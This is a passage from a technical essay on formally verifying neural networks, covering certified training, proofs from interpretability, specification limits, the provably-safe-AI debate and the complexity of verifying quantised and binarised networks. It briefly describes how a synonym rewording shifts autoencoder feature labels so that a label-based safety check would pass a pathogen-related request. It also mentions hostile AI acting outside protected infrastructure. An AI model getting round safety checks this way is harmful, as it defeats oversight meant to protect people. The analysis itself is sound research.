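(1 − α) × (loss at the attack) + α × (interval loss)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and is often small. A low value of this mixture proves nothing. With α = 0.01, for example, an interval loss of 10 adds only 0.1. The proof has to come from a verifier after training.

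The 2026 verification competition included six networks trained with MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10, Ladner and colleagues report 83.54% standard accuracy (on unchanged images) and 66.04% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to two brightness levels out of 255. At 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

Ordinary training can exceed 95% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, usually with larger networks, but attacks at these radii make these networks misclassify almost every image. The next table compares methods designed for robustness. Each entry gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

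| Training method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 88.2 / 1.2 | 78.2 / 0.0 |
| Interval training alone | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition networks | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 |

The first row comes from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), and its certified figures cover only 500 images. The interval, AD-CERT and SortNet figures come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). That paper's method, AD-CERT, trains a network to match an adversarially trained "teacher" even on attacked images, and adds an interval loss.

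De Palma's experiment shows how much verifiability depends on training. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, an adversarially trained teacher network resisted a strong set of attacks on 73.3% of test images, but a verifier could certify only 1.2%. A student network trained with interval bounds and distillation from the teacher resisted the attacks on 70.7% and had a certified accuracy of 64.4%. Both were ReLU networks with the same architecture, so neither differentiability nor size explains the difference.

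At 8/255, the student's standard accuracy was 23 percentage points below the teacher's. SortNet, which uses sorting operations and is 1-Lipschitz by design, has the highest certified accuracy at this radius, but at 2/255 it is well behind the best ReLU networks. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at large radii.

Some of the apparent loss comes from the verifier's time limit. A wider version of the competition's 2/255 network had higher standard accuracy, 85.37%, but lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.33% of images, even with 1,000 seconds per image, so the wider network may be robust on more images than the narrower one.

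### Specifications as loss functions

Certified training mostly deals with local robustness. Differentiable logics cover many more properties by translating a logical specification into a loss that measures how badly the network violates it. In DL2, for example, the condition a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. The loss is 0 when the specification holds and positive when it fails.

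Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, describe a specification language that produces such losses. Their example is a network that steers a car in a crosswind, using its current and previous measured distances from the centre of the road, p and q. If both measurements are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output y has to keep y + 2p − q between −1.25 and 1.25. A suitable loss is

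max(0, |y + 2p − q| − 1.25)

For p = 1, q = 0.5 and y = −0.1, the sum is 1.4 and the loss is 0.15. The slope of the loss with respect to y is 1, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower y.

Training calculates the loss only on sampled inputs, so a low loss doesn't prove that a property holds for every input. For example, the claim that the absolute-difference network never outputs more than 0.9 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1 is false, but only 1% of the input square violates it, near two of the corners. The average loss over the whole square is about 0.0003, and a random batch of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no violation. Using gradients to search for violations would make them easier to find, but a failed search wouldn't prove that none exist.

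Guaranteeing that this kind of training produces a network that meets its specification is an open problem, according to Daggitt and colleagues. Vehicle therefore also translates the specification into queries for a separate verifier. In the car example, the verifier proved the steering condition for the trained network. A further proof about the car's motion showed that the car stays on the road if the wind and the sensor errors remain within set limits.

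Cordeiro and colleagues consider differentiable logics the weakest way to train a network to satisfy a property. Interval training offers stronger guarantees, but for a much smaller range of specifications.

### Guarantees before training

Proving in advance that a training run will produce an acceptable network would be better still. Cordeiro and colleagues list a few computer-checked proofs about learning, including one that training converges for a perceptron, a single unit that separates two classes with a straight boundary. In the textbook version, if some boundary through the origin separates the classes with a margin of at least γ, and no input is further than R from the origin, the perceptron needs at most (R/γ)² corrections. The theorem does not apply to XOR, because no straight line separates its two classes.

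Other proofs limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. If there are N possible networks and m independent training examples, a standard result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data from the same source exceeds the training error by at most

√((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

This holds for whichever network training finds. With six 8-bit weights, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.001, the limit is about 0.02, or 2 percentage points. With 17 million 32-bit weights, the formula gives more than 60, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Even a good limit applies only to average performance, so it can't rule out a rare dangerous input.

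Training is also hard to reproduce exactly. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated a training run on different platforms. A proof about one trained network may therefore not apply to another trained with the same data and settings.

Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing an architecture that has the required property for all weights. SortNet's Lipschitz limit, for example, holds before training starts and after every step. But how far the limit protects a particular image still depends on the margin between the class scores, which depends on the weights that training finds.

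## What a proof needs that trained weights do not supply

People verify ordinary software by writing down what should be true at various points in the program and proving each statement from earlier ones. Training a network produces only weights, so anyone who wants a short proof has to discover such statements afterwards. A proof also needs a specification, and for many tasks nobody can write one. A logic gate network trained on the same data would have both problems, so neither has much to do with differentiability.

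### Loop invariants

Program verification is undecidable in general, but engineers don't need a method that works for every possible program. They need a proof for one program, and they can write that program with the proof in mind. Loops are usually the difficult part because they can run any number of times. The following loop divides a whole number a, which may be 0, by a positive whole number b:

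1. Set q to 0 and r to a.
2. While r is at least b, subtract b from r and add 1 to q.

At the end, q should be the quotient and r the remainder. The proof relies on a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is

a = q·b + r, with r ≥ 0

For a = 17 and b = 5, the pair (q, r) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2), and 5q + r is 17 every time. The general proof is short:

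- Before the loop, q is 0 and r is a, so q·b + r = a.
- One pass turns q·b + r into (q + 1)·b + (r − b), which is the same number. A pass happens only if r is at least b, so r − b can't be negative.
- The loop stops when r is less than b. Then a = q·b + r with r between 0 and b − 1, which is the definition of quotient and remainder.
- The loop does stop, because r falls by at least 1 in every pass and never drops below 0.

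This covers infinitely many inputs. A weaker invariant, such as r ≥ 0 alone, would be true but useless because it doesn't involve q. No algorithm can find a strong enough invariant for every loop, but checking a proposed one is often routine algebra. The programmer usually knows the invariant already, since it is the reason the loop works.

Engineers divide larger programs into modules, each with a contract that states what the module requires and what it guarantees. A program that converts minutes into hours and minutes can rely on the division loop's contract, so its verifier doesn't have to look inside the loop. Types, such as "b is a whole number", are simple contracts that software checks automatically. With contracts, a program of 1,000 modules needs about 1,000 fairly small proofs. Without them, 1,000 modules with two possible paths each could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of paths, the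 same combinatorial explosion that activation patterns cause in a ReLU network.

### Looking for invariants in a trained network

One such property of the absolute-difference network is that its two units are never on at the same time. Given this property, the interval bound falls from 2 to 1, and the verifier doesn't have to split anything.

But the property holds only because a person chose weights that are exact opposites. Gradient descent changes weights to lower the loss, which usually depends only on the outputs. After the single training step in the backpropagation example, the first unit computes ReLU(1.04·x1 − 0.985·x2) and the second still computes ReLU(x2 − x1). At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.92, both are on, so the property no longer holds. It is still true that whenever both units are on, each outputs less than 0.06. This weaker statement gives a bound of about 1.07 on the output, which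 is good enough for most purposes. But somebody has to find it, and a network with a million units could need a huge number of such statements.

It is easier to treat the whole network as one module with a contract at its edges. Cordeiro and colleagues split the proof about a program that contains a network into three parts:

1. The network satisfies a property of its numerical inputs and outputs.
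2. Any network with that property solves the real task correctly, once other code has translated real quantities into numbers and back.
3. Any component that solves the task correctly makes the whole program meet its specification.

Only the first part needs a neural network verifier. The translation also causes problems. For example, a yes-or-no input becomes 1.0 or 0.0, but verifiers usually allow every number in between because treating each option as a separate case takes too much computation. A verifier can then report a counterexample at 0.97, which is not a possible input in the real task.

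Ladner and Althoff also propose putting contracts inside the network, to link proofs about a language model's blocks. If one block's outputs don't fit the box of inputs that the next block accepts, they suggest using more computation to get tighter bounds, enlarging the box, or retraining the block. Retraining is closest to what programmers do, because it changes the model to suit the proof.

### Proofs from reverse engineering

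If missing structure makes networks hard to verify, working out how a network does its task should lead to shorter proofs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm that a trained network's weights implement. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single attention head, which sets how much each input number contributes to the output. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

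There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by running the model on all of them. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that the accuracy is at least some percentage. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute that percentage.

The attention head in these networks gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. The table shows five of the strategies, with results averaged over all the networks.

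| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to avoid checking those one by one | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention, with a careful error bound | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same simplification with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

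The second strategy works because if a network of this type is right about certain simpler sequences, containing only the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right about the original sequence. The proof is about four million times shorter than running every input, loses less than five percentage points, and requires only a modest understanding of the network. Using the rest of the explanation made the proof another 16 times shorter but lost 25 points.

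Understanding a network shortens proofs about it, at least for this task, but an explanation has to be very accurate to be useful. For proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better bounds on networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers. They seemed unable to shorten the parts of the proofs that covered what they didn't understand, such as how the weights do the copying.

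The main obstacle was noise, the many small differences between the real weights and the explanation. These differences mostly cancel out, but a proof must allow for the worst case unless someone can explain why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately and combined the worst cases, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If they are right, understanding a network better would not yield short proofs of some true facts about it.

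### Explanations that fail

A failed proof can also show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Two research groups had already published different explanations of how such networks work.

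Wu and colleagues found a more detailed explanation, part of which is the absolute-difference network. Every rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the networks can represent this as 1 or −1. Two ReLU units then compute the absolute difference between two such values, which is 0 if they match and 2 if they don't.

The proof starts with an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so a single run gives the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others on every input. The proof then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be correct.

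On 100 trained networks, the method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but for about half it proved nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did deviate from the explanation. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations never proved an accuracy above 0%, but they note that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the problem may be in how they turned it into a proof.

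*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the same test to networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. It explains the ReLU units as approximating an integral by adding up many small slices. This explanation gives a useful error bound for all inputs, which can be computed in time proportional to the number of weights.

All these proofs took a lot of human work for tiny networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, an attached network that describes the numbers at many layers of a model through one shared list of features. If layer l can magnify errors by a factor of K, the errors obey

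error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

If K = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the bound reaches 10.23 after ten layers. In practice the procedure gives useful bounds for single multi-layer perceptron layers but not for a whole model, even one with only 33 million weights.

Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same unit together. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on these interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, while reconstruction error grew by only about 20%. This makes the model's computation easier to describe one feature at a time, but the bounds would still have to improve a great deal.

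### Circuits

Other researchers look for the part of a network that performs a given task, called a circuit. They usually check it by replacing everything outside the circuit with fixed values and seeing whether the output stays nearly the same on some sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the outputs of the circuit and the full network stay close for every input in a region. They joined the two at the input and had the verifier bound the difference between their outputs.

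The sample-based circuits did badly under this stricter test:

| Images | Sample-based circuits that hold across the region | Time per sample-based circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Runway images for taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

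The proved circuits held in every case and were only slightly larger, but they aren't necessarily the smallest possible. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a circuit that outputs the XOR of three parts, which compute x2, x1 and x1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller one that works.

This result is weaker support for the idea that understanding shortens proofs, because the method uses a verifier to give people more reliable explanations. The method therefore can't handle networks that are too large for the verifier.

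Training can also make circuits simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string has nine connections.

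Another circuit found by Gao and colleagues tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They realised that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, in ordinary models as well. They tested their circuits by removing parts, not by proof, but a proof could use a statement like "this signal is the average number of opening brackets".

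Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models.

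### A perfect verifier

A verifier that instantly gave a correct answer for any network and any specification would eliminate the difficulties with running time, loose bounds and missing invariants. People would still have to state exactly what they want to know, and they can't always do that.

| Question | Can anyone write it as a specification? |
|---|---|
| Does the collision-avoidance network ever advise "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is straight ahead and approaching? | Yes, as ranges for five measurements |
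| Can changing every pixel of this photograph by up to 1/255 change the predicted class? | Yes |
| Do these two networks always give outputs within 0.01 of each other? | Yes |
| Can this language model ever output a particular password? | Yes |
| Does the network recognise every picture of a cat? | No, because nobody can define which lists of pixel values show a cat |
| Does the language model ever do harm? | No, because harm depends on what happens after the model produces its output |

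The obvious workarounds replace the original question with a different one. Checking whether the network gives the right answer on 50,000 photographs that people have labelled is an ordinary test and needs no verifier. Local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same under small changes to a given image, leaves out nearly all pictures of cats. A network can also satisfy it without recognizing cats, because one that outputs "cat" for every image passes every robustness query about a cat photograph.

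Another option is to use a second network as the definition, and ask whether the first recognises everything that the second classifies as a cat. The perfect verifier could answer this, but any mistakes in the second network would become part of the specification. The answer might still be useful, since people could look at each counterexample and decide which network was wrong.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related problem with the inputs. A specification should cover only inputs that could occur in use, but most tasks have no mathematical definition of those inputs either. The usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples. They also complain that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in the standard query format. Better software can fix the length of the queries, but it can't supply missing definitions,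 such as a mathematical definition of a cat.

Replacing the network with a program made of discrete rules wouldn't help with these questions, because the specification would still be missing. The program might be easier to analyse, but that is no advantage when the verifier is already perfect.

### The dispute over real-world guarantees

Some advocates of formal verification hope to use it to guard against the dangers of very capable AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, and compares the ban to the rules for selling medicines. The comparison fits quantitative bounds better than proofs, because evidence about medicines comes from trials on people rather than deduction.

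Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about the real world are out of reach. Formal verification works on systems whose rules are fully known, and physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, models and measurements of the starting conditions would be very hard to make accurate enough for a proof to give a strong guarantee. Dickson says engineers have known about these limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed them.

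An advocate of provably safe AI replied in the comments, agreeing with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. The advocate argued that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems so that a proof is possible. They also argued that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Finally, they argued that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce, and said some experts expect it to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026.

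The forecast about AI has come true, and proofs that are easy to produce also strengthen the argument about design. But neither provides a specification. The argument from physics also lacks one, because complete laws of physics would predict how atoms move without defining which arrangements count as harm.

Another commenter gave an example from software that involves no physics. A programmer can prove that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that a program never sends a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might contact and every way those systems could fail.

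When pressed, the advocate described a narrower goal of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. That means software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. An untrusted AI could also supply designs with proofs that a simple trusted program would check. This goal largely withstands Dickson's criticism because it mostly concerns systems that people build themselves and can describe exactly. But as one critic replied, it doesn't stop a hostile AI from acting outside the protected infrastructure.

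The speaker in the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also likes formal verification as one tool among several, but objects that many papers "substantially over-claim". The most defensible guarantees state their assumptions about the world, like the earlier proof that a car stays on the road if the wind and sensor errors remain within set limits. Engineers then have to measure whether the wind stays within those limits.

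### Symbols without a link to the world

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that systems based on logic or probability are no more interpretable than neural networks if nothing connects their symbols to the things they are supposed to represent. He disputes the idea that logical systems avoid some of these problems because their parts have readable names. The forum thread *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* links to his argument.

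Suppose a driving program has the rule "if PEDESTRIAN_AHEAD is true, then brake". Proving that the car brakes whenever the variable is true is trivial. But that proof isn't about pedestrians, because it would be just as valid if the variable were named X17. To prove something about pedestrians, one would also have to show that the variable is true whenever a pedestrian is ahead. A trained network usually sets that variable from camera images, so specifying when a pedestrian is ahead raises the same problem as defining a cat.

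One objection is that many symbols don't need a link to anything outside the computer. An account balance in a bank's software is whatever the software records, so a proof that transfers never lose money is about the actual balances. "The largest of four numbers" doesn't need an outside link either, which is why Gross and colleagues could prove something meaningful about their networks.

Readable structure can also help even when some symbols are doubtful. The person who started the thread cites HOUDINI, a system that searches for a program combining standard operations with trained networks. People can see how the program's parts fit together, even if they can't see inside each one. Likewise, the rule in the driving program shows exactly which link to the world needs checking. The same person noticed that critics of Wentworth's post had questioned how interpretable such systems are in concrete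 cases.

Wentworth's argument seems right for claims about the outside world, but it goes too far if it means that structure makes no difference. The argument also applies to the labels researchers attach to features inside language models. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, the word "culture" in a sentence first activates features about growing a pathogen. After a small rewording that keeps the meaning, the strongest features are about workplace culture, so a safety check that relies on the labels would let the request through.

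Swapping a single word for a synonym left only about eight or nine of the sparse autoencoder's 20 strongest features among the strongest in the worst layer of GPT-2. Retraining the autoencoder at one layer with a verifier's bounds cut its proven worst-case error by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 features provably stayed among the strongest under every change of wording considered. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the single-word swaps.

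## Whether discrete models are easier to verify

Some discrete models are far easier to verify than ordinary neural networks, but mostly for reasons other than being discrete. Premise 4 of the argument, that people can reason exactly about discrete or symbolic models, can be tested on four kinds of model trained on data: networks with few-bit numbers, networks whose weights and activations take only two or three values, circuits of logic gates, and decision trees. A single decision tree is easy to verify. For all the others, including groups of trees that vote, exact verification is at least NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks, and researchers have made it fast only by adding restrictions.

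### Whole numbers can be harder than real ones

Linear programming takes polynomial time. Integer programming looks for whole numbers that satisfy the same kind of inequalities, and it is NP-complete. The four contradictory clauses from the discussion of 3-SAT show the difference. Written as inequalities, they are

x1 + x2 ≥ 1

(1 − x1) + (1 − x2) ≥ 1

x1 + (1 − x2) ≥ 1

(1 − x1) + x2 ≥ 1

If x1 and x2 can be any numbers between 0 and 1, then x1 = x2 = 0.5 satisfies all four clauses. Setting every variable to 0.5 works for any list of clauses with at least two different variables each, so no search is needed. But if the variables have to be 0 or 1, finding a solution means solving the satisfiability problem.

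Networks without activation functions are easy to verify with real inputs, but they also become hard to verify when inputs are restricted to 0 or 1, because the inequalities in the specification can then encode a 3-SAT formula on their own.

### Quantised networks

A quantised network computes with numbers of a small fixed width, such as 8 bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that verifying such a network is still NP-complete when the specification consists of linear inequalities. They don't find this result surprising and compare it to integer programming.

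Membership in NP is easier to show here than for real numbers. A counterexample has only a few digits per input, so it can serve as its own certificate, and a computer can check it by running the network once. The hardness proof still works because the logic gates made of ReLUs need only very simple weights. The whole-number part of each number also needs enough bits to count the clauses, but ten bits are enough for 1,000 clauses.

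The certificate argument works for any activation function that a computer can evaluate quickly, so it also covers quantised tanh and sigmoid networks. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can settle every query about the real-valued versions of these networks. Discreteness does help here, because a search over a finite number of possible inputs must eventually end, though it may be slow.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which is why many people think that quantisation makes verification harder. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and is probably larger. Henzinger and colleagues wrote that the additional hardness "really comes from the quantized neural networks",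 because finding values that satisfy the paper's specifications is only an NP problem.

Alsmann and colleagues think that this is a misreading. The theorem uses specifications in bit-vector logic, which can refer to single bits of an output and combine conditions with "not" and "or". The NP-completeness results for real-valued networks use plain linear inequalities, so the two aren't comparable, and Alsmann and colleagues blame the richer specification language for the jump to PSPACE. Their results for each combination are:

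| Arithmetic | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector logic |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width stated in the query, fixed-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width stated in the query, floating-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and no harder than NEXP |

The first row suggests that the specification language isn't the whole explanation, since bit-vector logic makes no difference to a network that is already quantised. The difficulty also rises only if the query states the bit width as a number. Writing the width 1,048,576 takes only 21 binary digits, but a single number that wide can hold the complete truth table of a function of 20 Boolean variables, with one bit per entry, and the PSPACE-hardness proof uses numbers in this way. Linear inequalities don't allow this, because whenever they have a solution, they have one with a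 manageable number of digits. Hardware uses 8, 16 or 32 bits, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on ordinary quantised networks.

Quantised graph neural networks, however, are PSPACE-hard to verify even with linear specifications. These networks compute an output for one point in a graph from information about that point and its neighbours. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) gives the example of a network that looks for bots among the accounts of a social network. Its specification is to flag every account that sends 100 or more messages a minute. A counterexample is a graph of accounts, which can be exponentially larger than the network, so the difficulty seems to come from the unknown graph rather than the rounding. The PSPACE upper bound holds for any reasonable activation function, a result that again depends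 on the numbers being discrete.

In practice, rounding removes the straight pieces that verifiers for ReLU networks rely on. A ReLU has two linear cases, but with 8-bit outputs it becomes a staircase with up to 256 flat steps, which linear programming handles poorly. Henzinger and colleagues reported in 2020 that verifiers for quantised networks could handle only much smaller networks than verifiers for idealised ones. Their improvements made verifying quantised networks up to about a thousand times faster than with earlier tools, but still not competitive with verifying idealised networks. Companies seem to find quantised networks accurate enough to use. Tesla, for example, designed its Autopilot hardware to run 8-bit networks.

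### Binarised networks as counting problems

Binarised networks are the extreme case of quantisation. Those in Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, have activations of 0 or 1 and weights of −1, 0 or 1, so each unit only has to count. A binarised relative of the absolute-difference network computes XOR with three units:

h1 = 1 if x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

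h2 = 1 if x2 − x1 ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

y = 1 if h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If "not x2" stands for 1 − x2, the first condition becomes x1 + (not x2) ≥ 1.5. Each term is 0 or 1, so both must be 1. Likewise, the second unit requires both x2 and "not x1" to be 1, and the third requires at least one of h1 and h2 to be 1. The sums are always whole numbers, so rounding the thresholds up to whole numbers doesn't change any unit's output, and the translation is exact.

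Such units can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so binarised networks can contain any logic circuit, and verifying them is NP-complete. But the translation allows verifiers to use SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true and which engineers have improved for decades. A SAT solver picks a value for a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records which choices caused it and never tries that combination again.

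Ordinary SAT solvers accept only clauses, and expressing "at least 50 of these 100 variables are true" takes thousands of them. Jia and Rinard modified a solver to keep a running count for each unit instead, and this change alone made verification more than 100 times faster.

They also reduced the number of brightness levels in the images. When training for robustness, they rounded pixel values to steps twice as large as the change an attacker could make, so an attacker could usually choose only between two neighbouring levels for each pixel.

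The table compares their smaller networks with ReLU networks of the same architecture that Xiao and colleagues trained to be easy to verify. Times are averages per image, and each accuracy entry lists certified accuracy first, then standard accuracy.

| Data and radius | Binarised, time | Binarised, accuracy | ReLU, time | ReLU, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.016 s | 89.3 / 97.4 | 5.5 s | 94.3 / 98.7 |
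| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.015 s | 66.4 / 94.3 | 7.1 s | 80.7 / 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.027 s | 26.1 / 46.6 | 66 s | 45.9 / 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.033 s | 18.9 / 37.8 | 61 s | 20.3 / 40.5 |

Verifying the binarised networks was about 340 to 2,400 times faster, but they were less accurate in every row. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, their certified accuracy was 20 percentage points lower. With a larger architecture, the binarised networks had higher certified accuracy at the larger radius for each dataset, 77.6% against 59.6% on MNIST and 22.6% against 19.8% on CIFAR-10. Part of that advantage came from the time limit, because the verifier for ReLU networks ran out of time on 24.1% of the MNIST images and 5.4% of the CIFAR-10 images.

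The ReLU figures are also old. The MTL-IBP network in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, more than twice the best result for a binarised network in 2020.

### What made the binarised networks fast

In Jia and Rinard's own experiments, binarisation wasn't always enough to make verification fast. They made two changes to how they trained the networks and measured the effect on the solver. The first two rows of the table are for small networks with ordinary training, and the last two are for larger, adversarially trained ones.

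| Change in training | Data and radius | Average solving time | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights spread evenly over the layers | MNIST, 0.1 | 756 s → 0.002 s | 97.6% → 97.4% |
| Zero weights spread evenly over the layers | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.267 s → 0.003 s | 54.8% → 55.2% |
| Low counting thresholds | MNIST, 0.3 | 2,443 s → 0.005 s | 98.9% → 96.3% |
| Low counting thresholds | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 206 s → 0.009 s | 53.9% → 35.2% |

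In the first row, both networks had about the same share of zero weights overall, 81% before the change and 84% after it. But in the first layer, the share was only 16% before the change and 91% after it. The first two layers are convolutional, so they apply the same few weights all over the image. Each nonzero weight there adds a connection at every position, and a network with few nonzero weights overall can still have a dense early layer.

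The second change was a penalty on high thresholds. Suppose a unit outputs 1 only if at most b of its inputs are true. If b is 3, the solver can determine the output as soon as it has found four true inputs, but if b is 148, it needs 149. On MNIST the penalty reduced the average threshold from 148 to about 3. It lowered standard accuracy by less than three percentage points on MNIST, but by almost 19 on CIFAR-10.

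Each average comes from only 40 images, with a limit of one hour per image, so the slowest averages may be too low. Even so, solving times for the networks in this table, all binarised, differ by a factor of up to almost half a million.

Binary values may help in some cases, but they don't guarantee fast verification. With unevenly spread zeros, the binarised MNIST network took 756 seconds per image to verify, while a ReLU network of the same architecture took 5.5 seconds at the same radius. On CIFAR-10 the binarised network was faster, taking 0.267 seconds compared with 66 seconds for the ReLU network.

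### The value of exact arithmetic

Discreteness does give binarised networks one advantage. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, so a proof about the network's formula also holds for the program that runs it, as long as the program uses the same whole-number thresholds. Attacks that exploit rounding errors in a verified ReLU network therefore don't work on a verified binarised one.

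A user still has to trust the solver. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the standard format for SAT proofs doesn't support the counting conditions in Jia and Rinard's solver, so separate software can't check the solver's results without further work. The paper also notes that no fully verified proof checker exists for ordinary network verifiers.

SAT solvers also make it easy to combine conditions. Jia and Rinard verified a pair of networks that gives an answer only when both agree. An attack then has to make both networks choose the same wrong class. On MNIST at radius 0.3, such attacks existed for 17.2% of images, compared with 22.4% for the better of the two networks alone, and the solver averaged 0.003 seconds per image.

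Exact verification is especially useful for binarised networks because gradient attacks on them are unreliable. The true slopes are zero, so an attacker must use substitutes. With one common choice of substitute slopes, a CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on 22.8% of images, but the verifier showed that it was robust on only 11.1%. Better slopes, together with training on counterexamples from the verifier, narrowed the gap, with the network resisting attacks on 26.4% of images and verified as robust on 22.6%.

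### Binarised traffic signs in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition included three binarised networks that recognise German traffic signs. They have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, and their designers chose the architectures for accuracy. The two with a few real-valued parameters correctly classify 96.5% and 95.3% of the German test images, and the one with only binary parameters correctly classifies 81.5%. The 45 queries covered three images per network and five perturbation sizes, with up to 480 seconds allowed for each query.

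According to Ladner and colleagues, no tool proved any of these properties. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. The other ten tools found none.

Most of the properties were false, so there were at most nine to prove. The tools were mostly designed for continuous networks, and they didn't include Jia and Rinard's solver. Jumps loosen the bounds, as they do in the Gemma autoencoders, and this probably made proofs harder for these tools. So the result doesn't show that nobody could verify these networks, but binarisation clearly didn't make them easy to verify. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest traffic sign network, though some of those properties allowed only a few pixels to change.

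### Logic gate networks

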